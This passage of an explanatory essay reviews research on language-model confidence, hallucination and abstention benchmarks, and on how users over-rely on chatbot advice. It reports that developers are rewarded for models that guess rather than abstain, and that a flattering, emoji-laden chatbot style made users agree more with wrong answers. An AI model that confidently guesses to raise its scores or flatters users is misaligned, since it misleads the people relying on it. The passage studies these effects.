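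Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it isn't. They show that developers who want high scores have a reason to build models that guess. They don't show how much of any model's behaviour comes from this, and some developers already report scores that penalise wrong answers. The proposal also treats every response as right, wrong or an abstention, though Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that scoring phrases such as "I would guess" would be desirable too.

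### Internal probability, stated confidence and tone

Suppose the tenant's chatbot runs on a model that gives "two months" a probability of 60%. The chatbot states this answer plainly, which makes it sound almost certain. When the tenant asks how sure it is, it replies "95%". The 60% is the model's internal probability, which the software computes but users normally never see. The 95% is its stated confidence, which is just more generated text. The assertive tone of the original answer may be unrelated to either number.

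A model may divide its internal probability for one answer among several wordings, such as "two months" and "eight weeks", so researchers can't always read that probability directly. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, got round this in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D. For short-answer questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and read the probability it gave to "true". They cite research in which such methods were more accurate than asking a model to say how sure it was, though that research used models that are now old.

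A model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer. If its training text leads it to give the old notice period a high probability, and developers make its tone match that probability exactly, it will still sound sure, and the tenant will get no warning that the period is out of date.

### Can models tell when they are likely to be wrong?

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc think language models lack metacognition, the monitoring of one's own errors. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, they also make the stronger claim that "there is no internal symmetry break between truthful and false continuations". If they are right, nothing inside a model would distinguish its true answers from its false ones.

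The evidence is against the stronger claim. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards, the model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues cite studies in which a model's internal state distinguished truthful statements from lies and from made-up answers.

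A model's answers to repeated questions also provide information about its errors. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right and wrong. The wrong-answer percentages are calculated from the paper's scores with and without a one-point penalty.

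| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the agreement check | Wrong, with the agreement check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

With Gemini 3 Pro, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers and a seventh of the right ones, so the two must differ in some way the check can detect. This also suggests that users can ask the same question in two separate conversations and look up the answer if the replies differ. Agreement proves much less, since a model that learned the old law will probably repeat it. About one in eight of the answers Gemini 3 Pro still gave after the check was wrong.

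The weaker claim, that models lack metacognition in the human sense, is harder to test. A signal can predict a model's errors without showing that the model monitors itself, just as a thermometer's reading predicts fever without the thermometer monitoring its own health. For the user, the important question is whether information about likely errors affects what the chatbot writes. The three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave were different, which suggested that it was guessing, but each reply contained only a date.

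### Abstention in 2026

Kalai and colleagues also told the four models, which date from 2025, how many points they would lose for a wrong answer. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but still not often enough. At penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero without the agreement check, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher.

For newer models, the best available evidence is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall with 6,000 questions on subjects including law, health and business. Its main score runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise it, wrong answers lower it, and abstaining has no penalty, so a model that is right as often as it is wrong scores 0. When the paper came out in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the highest score was 4.8. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached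 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 43.

That score depends mostly on how many questions the models answer correctly, and less on how well they abstain. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly, so its score of 43 implies that it got about 24% wrong and gave no full answer to the remaining 9%. If it had got that 9% wrong too, it would still have scored 34. It gave a wrong answer to nearly three quarters of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

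With a three-point penalty for each wrong answer, the same results would give a score slightly below zero, about −5. The model might abstain more if told about the penalty, as the earlier models did. But a tenant who asks about a notice period doesn't usually say how serious a mistake would be.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the responses that weren't correct. The lowest rate in September 2026 was 1%, for a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B. A program that always said "I don't know" would have a rate of 0% but be useless, so a low rate is good only if the model also answers many questions correctly.

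Models that know more will still need to decline some questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that some questions have no available answer, however capable the model, but that a model can always abstain.

### What users infer from an answer

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people can tell from a chatbot's answer whether it is likely to be right. They showed 301 people in the United States questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct without seeing the model's internal probability. The multiple-choice questions came from a test on which people without expertise do little better than chance, so participants had to rely mostly on the explanation.

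When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right. The models' internal probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than participants did, which means the explanations left out information about reliability that the models had.

The overestimation may partly reflect the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues selected them to cover a wide range of internal probabilities, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. People used to chatbots doing better would naturally guess too high. This can't explain why participants were worse than the internal probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones, since that depends on how their estimates varied between answers, not on the average estimate.

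The researchers also varied the length of the explanations. Longer ones made participants more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. A user who asks for more detail may therefore become more confident in the same wrong answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found that access to mostly wrong AI advice roughly doubled users' confidence in themselves.

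### When hedging helps

A hedge is a phrase such as "I'm not sure" or "probably" that makes a statement sound less confident. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a first-person hedge, participants agreed with it less and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. An impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The size of the effect may have changed since 2024, as people have become more experienced with chatbots.

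Steyvers and colleagues tested whether hedges help more when they match the probability the model assigns to its answer. They had the models write explanations in wording that conveyed low, medium or high confidence, each at three lengths. Participants' confidence followed the wording. The researchers then considered the case where readers see low-confidence wording only when the model's internal probability is low, and high-confidence wording only when it is high. In that case, readers' estimates came closer to the models' real accuracy, and readers got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

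Hedging helps users find errors only if the chatbot hedges more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and hedges on 20 of the 100 (these figures are invented). If it hedges on 12 of the 20 wrong answers and 8 of the 80 right ones, a user who checks the hedged answers will find 12 errors, and 90% of the unhedged answers will be right. If it hedges on 20 answers at random, the user will find only about four errors, and about 80% of the unhedged answers will be right, the same as for all 100.

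If a chatbot hedges on everything, the user can't tell which answers to check. A notice under every reply that AI can make mistakes is like the general warnings about misleading headlines described earlier, which lowered belief in true and false headlines alike. A hedge on one doubtful claim is more like a fact-checker's tag on a single headline. Hedging at random can do more harm than not hedging at all, because a user who discounts every hedged answer may also ignore good ones.

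Even a well-placed hedge can be hard to interpret. "Probably" might mean 60% to one reader and 90% to another, and a hedge on a whole paragraph doesn't show which sentence is in doubt. The tenant would learn more from "I'm sure landlords must give notice, but the period may have changed since May 2026", which identifies the part to look up.

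## When users accept, check or withhold judgement

After reading the chatbot's answer, the tenant can act on it, check it, or accept that they don't yet know how long they have. The earlier rule for when to check can extend to all three choices.

Suppose that acting on a right answer is worth 1 point, acting on a wrong one costs *L* points, and withholding judgement is worth 0. A check costs *c* points and shows whether the answer is right, and a user who finds that it is wrong withholds judgement. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the choices are worth on average:

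accept: *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

check: *p* − *c*

withhold judgement: 0

If *L* is 3 and *c* is 0.3, the user should withhold judgement when *p* is below 30%, check when it is between 30% and 90%, and accept when it is above 90%. A user who cannot check should accept when *p* is above 75% and otherwise withhold judgement, as in the earlier table of penalties.

Users can accept too many wrong answers because they care too little about mistakes or because they overestimate how often the chatbot is right. These problems need different remedies, since reminding people of the stakes does little for someone who is already sure the answer is right.

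### When AI advice replaces "I don't know"

Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with a total of 3,132 people to test whether access to AI changes how often people decline to answer. They asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They chose details that rarely appear in online text, so that a language model would tend to make up an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

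Participants could always decline. The researchers counted a blank, an "I don't know" or random typing as declining, but not a tentative guess such as "green?".

In Study 1a, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could send each question to the model. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so in Study 1b the researchers showed wrong answers prepared in advance. In that study, people declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

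In the other three studies, half the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In Studies 3 and 4, they saw a reminder of this before every question. Study 4 also displayed the AI's answer automatically. The table shows percentages of all questions.

| Study | Paid for accuracy? | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
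|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the AI's advice must have replaced some right answers as well as some blanks. It also made people much more confident. Among unpaid participants in Study 2, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

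Payment made people more careful with the AI's advice. In Study 2, paid participants asked for it on 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 for unpaid participants. In Study 3, the figures were 4.5 and 5.3. Paid participants also got more answers right. In Studies 3 and 4, they declined to answer slightly more often, but still far less than people without AI. Based on the Study 2 figures, a paid participant lost about 1 cent per question without AI and about 6 cents with it.

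Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that having a fluent answer available makes people quicker to conclude that they know enough to reply. A simpler explanation also fits the confidence ratings. When a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, people should answer if they are more than 50% sure. Paid participants with AI were 73.5% sure on average, so answering usually made sense given what they believed, and their mistake was believing the AI's advice. If this is right, telling people that it is fine to say "I don't know" would help less than showing them how often the AI is wrong on such questions.

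The researchers also argue that people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But the participants had little way of knowing that. When the researchers put the questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026, all three failed on Monica's car but were often right about the other films, so someone used to such models could reasonably expect help with film trivia.

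The design therefore isolates how people respond to bad advice and doesn't measure how useful AI help usually is. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether people would decline to answer as rarely if the advice were usually right. In that case, answering more often would mostly be a benefit. They also didn't record whether anyone looked up an answer elsewhere, so the studies compare accepting with withholding judgement and leave out checking.

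### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured what people do with both right and wrong advice. They propose adding a "System 3", reasoning by AI outside the brain, to the distinction between fast and slow thinking. They call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". This differs from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task, as with a calculator, and keeps thinking about the rest.

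Their three experiments used seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

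In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without AI got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with AI got 71.0% right when the AI's answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half the questions, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People with AI were also more confident (77% compared with 65%), and their confidence didn't fall significantly as the AI got more questions wrong.

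The 80% figure probably overstates how much people surrendered. The AI's wrong answer was the one people tend to reach by themselves, so some who "followed" it would have given it anyway. Following advice also doesn't show how much someone thought about it, since a person who looked for a mistake and missed it gives the same answer as one who never looked. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm, because who had AI and when it was wrong were both randomized.

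The same experiment shows that an imperfect assistant can still be useful. Although the AI was wrong about half the time, people with access to it got about 51% of the questions right, slightly more than people without it. If they had used it in the same way regardless of its accuracy, they would have done as well as people without it even if the AI had been right only 36% of the time, and they would have scored about 67% if it had been right 90% of the time. Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational.

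In the second experiment, with 485 people, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. On a question without AI, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the same limit, accuracy among people who consulted the AI at least twice was 71% when the AI was right and 12% when it was wrong. People in a hurry therefore have more to gain from a reliable chatbot, but less time to notice its mistakes.

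### Are sophisticated users more vulnerable?

Maynard speculates that cognitively sophisticated people may be more vulnerable to influence from AI. They may use it more, and so encounter more of its errors. They may scrutinise it less because they trust themselves to notice problems, or work with it so closely that its output feels like their own thinking. They may also be better at finding reasons for beliefs they got from it. Maynard cites research by Dan Kahan and colleagues in which people who were better with numbers were more politically polarised, because they used their skill selectively to support conclusions they preferred. He accepts that long experience with AI could equally make people better at judging it.

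Shaw and Nave's first experiment is evidence against the broad version of this idea. Participants took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Those who scored one standard deviation higher had about twice the odds of answering correctly when the AI was wrong, and about a quarter of the odds of following its wrong advice. People who enjoy effortful thinking also did better when the AI was wrong, and consulted it less.

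In the second experiment, neither trait predicted whether people followed the AI. But that analysis combined right and wrong advice, so it could have missed people who followed more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. Frequent users were no more intelligent than the others and enjoyed effortful thinking slightly less, the opposite of what we would expect from Maynard's point about exposure. Trust in AI mattered more consistently. In the first experiment, people one standard deviation higher in trust had more than three times the odds of following wrong advice.

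These results may depend on the task. Intelligent people can often work out the price of the ball, which gives them something to check the AI's answer against, but intelligence alone isn't enough to work out what Monica drives or when a housing law changed.

*Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues, 2026) examines intellectual humility, which means recognising that one's beliefs may be wrong and being open to changing them. This trait is closer to Maynard's point about misplaced self-confidence. The researchers asked 99 Polish students how humble they were about their knowledge of health. Each student then read one of three AI-written conversations about exercise and mental health. One was accurate, one contained unsupported claims, such as "exercise detoxifies the brain", and one contained made-up concepts,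 such as "cellular memory purification".

Humbler students found the two pseudoscientific conversations less credible (correlations of −0.39 and −0.46), but humility had almost no relationship with how credible students found the accurate one (−0.04). The researchers conclude that humility makes people selectively sceptical rather than sceptical of everything, which would mean it helps them tell accurate conversations from pseudoscientific ones.

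However, the evidence for a selective filter is weak because there were only 33 students per conversation. A standard test of the difference between −0.46 and −0.04 gives a p-value of about 0.07, so even the larger gap could be due to chance. Most students also rated themselves near the top of the scale on some questions, such as openness to new information, and people who call themselves humble may not be. If the result holds up, it would support Maynard's claim that overconfidence is dangerous, but not the claim that sophisticated people are more vulnerable, since a well-educated person can also be humble.

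Knowing about AI and feeling familiar with a subject may have opposite effects. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong about half of them. When the chatbot was wrong, people who knew more about AI and chatbots were more likely to answer correctly, with odds about 50% higher per standard deviation. People who felt more familiar with the topic were less likely to answer correctly, with odds about 36% lower. Neither measure tested what participants actually knew, but the second result resembles Choudhuri and colleagues' earlier finding that students comfortable with technology were more prone to disengage.

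The evidence therefore favours the claim that people are at risk when they feel more knowledgeable than they are, which is narrower than Maynard's claim. None of these studies followed people who had worked closely with AI for months, so they can't test his point about output that comes to feel like the user's own thinking.

### Feedback on errors

Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, tested payment and feedback together. Half the participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right.

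When these people consulted the AI, they rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92% compared with 88%). Discrimination, measured by *d*′ as before, rises from about 0.3 to 1.2, the clearest improvement in any of the experiments described here.

The experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from that of payment. Participants in the paid group also worked harder in general, getting 64% right on a question without AI compared with 42% in the other group. Bad advice still hurt their accuracy, and they got only 45.5% right when the AI was wrong.

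Jones and colleagues tested feedback without paying participants for accuracy. In their first experiment, 123 students discussed five reasoning questions with a language model and learned after each discussion whether their revised answer was right. The model argued for the right answer in all of the first four discussions for some students, in two of them for others, and in none for the rest.

Across the experiments with feedback, people accepted the position of consistently right models 67% of the time and that of consistently wrong models 21% of the time. Without feedback, they did no better than chance at telling right models from wrong ones. Trust tended to start high and fall when people saw errors, rather than start low and grow with success.

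But knowing that a source is usually right doesn't show which of its answers are wrong. In the first experiment, when a model that had been right four times argued for a false answer in the fifth discussion, it still moved students' confidence towards that answer by about 46 points, much the same as the average for all models with that record. The feedback had improved students' source vigilance, and this made them easier to mislead when a good source was wrong. A tenant who has had a year of correct answers about recipes and train times could likewise trust a wrong answer about a new law.

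Shaw and Nave's participants couldn't rely on a track record in this way, because the AI was right or wrong at random on each question. Their improvement probably came from examining individual answers more closely after learning that some were wrong.

People may also give more weight to an adviser's good record when the adviser is an AI. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, people accepted the position of AI advisers 83% of the time and that of human advisers 65%, and past accuracy helped the AI advisers more.

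The hardest part of providing feedback is finding the right answer. In an experiment the researchers already know it, but a chatbot user has to look it up or wait until a mistake becomes obvious. People can get some feedback by checking a few answers in each subject they ask about.

### Answering before the AI does

Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. In 2021, before chatbots came into wide use, Zana Buçinca and colleagues studied "cognitive forcing", or designing a system so that users have to engage with a problem themselves. Doctors and pilots use similar methods, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), such designs have reduced over-reliance on AI, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating, complex or cumbersome.

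Two newer experiments show that answering first isn't enough to stop people from following a model's wrong answers. Jones and colleagues had participants answer all 30 questions before discussing any of them. Without feedback, participants still followed the model about half the time, even though it was always wrong.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) had 400 people answer two logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT) and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered each question, read advice from GPT-4o that was equally likely to be good or bad, and answered again. On the LSAT questions, they got 36% right alone and 46% right after the advice. They would have got 62% right if they had always chosen correctly between their first answer and the advice when one of them was right. They scored lower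 because they followed some wrong advice and rejected some right advice.

Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice straight away, so neither can show how much answering first helps. Bo and colleagues had participants answer first partly because people who see the advice immediately may think less about the question, which could exaggerate over-reliance.

Answering a question before reading the chatbot's answer helps most when users have relevant knowledge they might otherwise disregard. If a tenant writes down "two months" based on an outdated rule and the chatbot gives the same answer, the tenant may only become more confident in that rule.

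### Warnings, highlighting and hints

Bo and colleagues also compared three ways of changing the advice itself. After every answer, one group saw a reminder to verify the information and adapt it to the problem. Another group saw words highlighted in red if the model had given them a low probability. A third group got the reasoning without the conclusion, so they had to work out which answer it supported.

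On the LSAT questions, the highlighting and the hints made people better at resisting wrong advice. They also seemed to make people refuse more of the right advice, though this effect wasn't statistically significant. So these methods may have done little more than lower trust. People also took significantly longer when using the hints.

The plain reminder did better. It helped people tell right advice from wrong, so they followed wrong advice less often and rejected right advice less often. This is surprising, since the same notice appeared under every answer and gave no clue to which ones were wrong. Perhaps it prompted people to reread the argument, which can help with a logic puzzle because all the information needed is on the page.

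There are several reasons not to expect much from such notices. The reminder improved discrimination only on the two LSAT questions, and none of the three methods improved it on the jar task. Final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups on either task. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a fixed message they see every day. In some conditions, participants' confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or refused the advice than after they had made the right choice, so greater confidence didn't show that they had used the advice well.

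### Verification buttons

A chatbot can also include a tool for checking its answers. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested such tools with 477 people who used an AI health assistant that gave false information. They varied how conversational the assistant's replies were. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a verification button before continuing, some could choose whether to click it, and the rest had neither the icon nor the button.

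People trusted the misinformation more when the assistant was more conversational. One of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Liao and Sundar found that a conversational style made people less likely to see the assistant as mechanical and incapable of judgement, a view that would otherwise have lowered their trust.

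The warning icon alone did not reduce trust. Only people who clicked a button became more sceptical, and when clicking was optional, nearly half of people clicked. Those who choose to click may already be more suspicious, so the results when clicking was required are better evidence that the button itself has an effect.

The study shows that checking lowered trust in false claims, but it can't show whether people got better at telling true claims from false ones, because the assistant made no true claims. A button that made people doubt everything would have had the same effect. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with an assistant that is sometimes right and measure how often people reject correct advice after clicking.

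Yazan and colleagues tested how a friendly style affected people's agreement with right and wrong answers. A neutral chatbot and a friendly one gave the same answers, but the friendly one added emojis and opened with "Amazing question!". The friendly version roughly doubled the odds of people agreeing with a wrong answer. It raised the odds of agreeing with a right answer by nearly as much, though that result fell just short of statistical significance. Friendliness therefore seems to have made people more trusting in general without helping them judge the answers.

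### Checking other sources

In the study by Yazan and colleagues, participants could also search the web or ask another chatbot. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened, which is more reliable than asking them afterwards whether they had checked.

Most of the 199 participants behaved the same way on every question, with 82 visiting ordinary websites for all six and 63 for none. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked its answers.

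People did visit websites more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but this judgement was a poor guide to whether its answer was right. People who rated a question as harder for the chatbot were much less likely to agree with it, and this was almost as true when it was right as when it was wrong. Their suspicion therefore led them to reject a good deal of correct advice. They gave the rating after answering, so some may have rated a question as hard because they had already decided that the chatbot was wrong.

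Consulting more AI sources predicted more correct answers overall, but visiting more websites didn't. This doesn't show that a second chatbot is a better check than a web search, because the researchers wrote most of the questions themselves and picked ones on which search results conflict or mislead. One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress from Champawat in India, but the chatbot answered the *Anopheles* mosquito, which is a type of animal and not an individual.

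Participants who consulted other AI sources also benefited mainly when the first chatbot was right. The researchers found no significant benefit when it was wrong, which fits the earlier evidence that AI systems tend to make the same mistakes. This is only an association, because participants chose which sources to open.

Searching online to evaluate false or misleading news made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate it as true in five experiments by Kevin Aslett and colleagues, which Yazan and colleagues cite. Fact-checkers search differently, using lateral reading, which produced the largest gains in the earlier review of training studies. That review covered how people judge texts by their sources, so it is only indirect evidence about people checking chatbots.

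Checking everything also uses up much of the time a chatbot saves. In one experiment that Yazan and colleagues describe, people using a chatbot checked claims faster than people reading Wikipedia passages, with about the same overall accuracy, but they did worse when the chatbot's explanation was wrong. In another, chatbot users visited fewer websites than search engine users and did no worse on the task.

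People who check every answer therefore spend time confirming many that are right, while those who never check also accept the wrong ones. The rule at the start of this section is to check when an error is fairly likely and would have serious consequences, as with the tenant's question.
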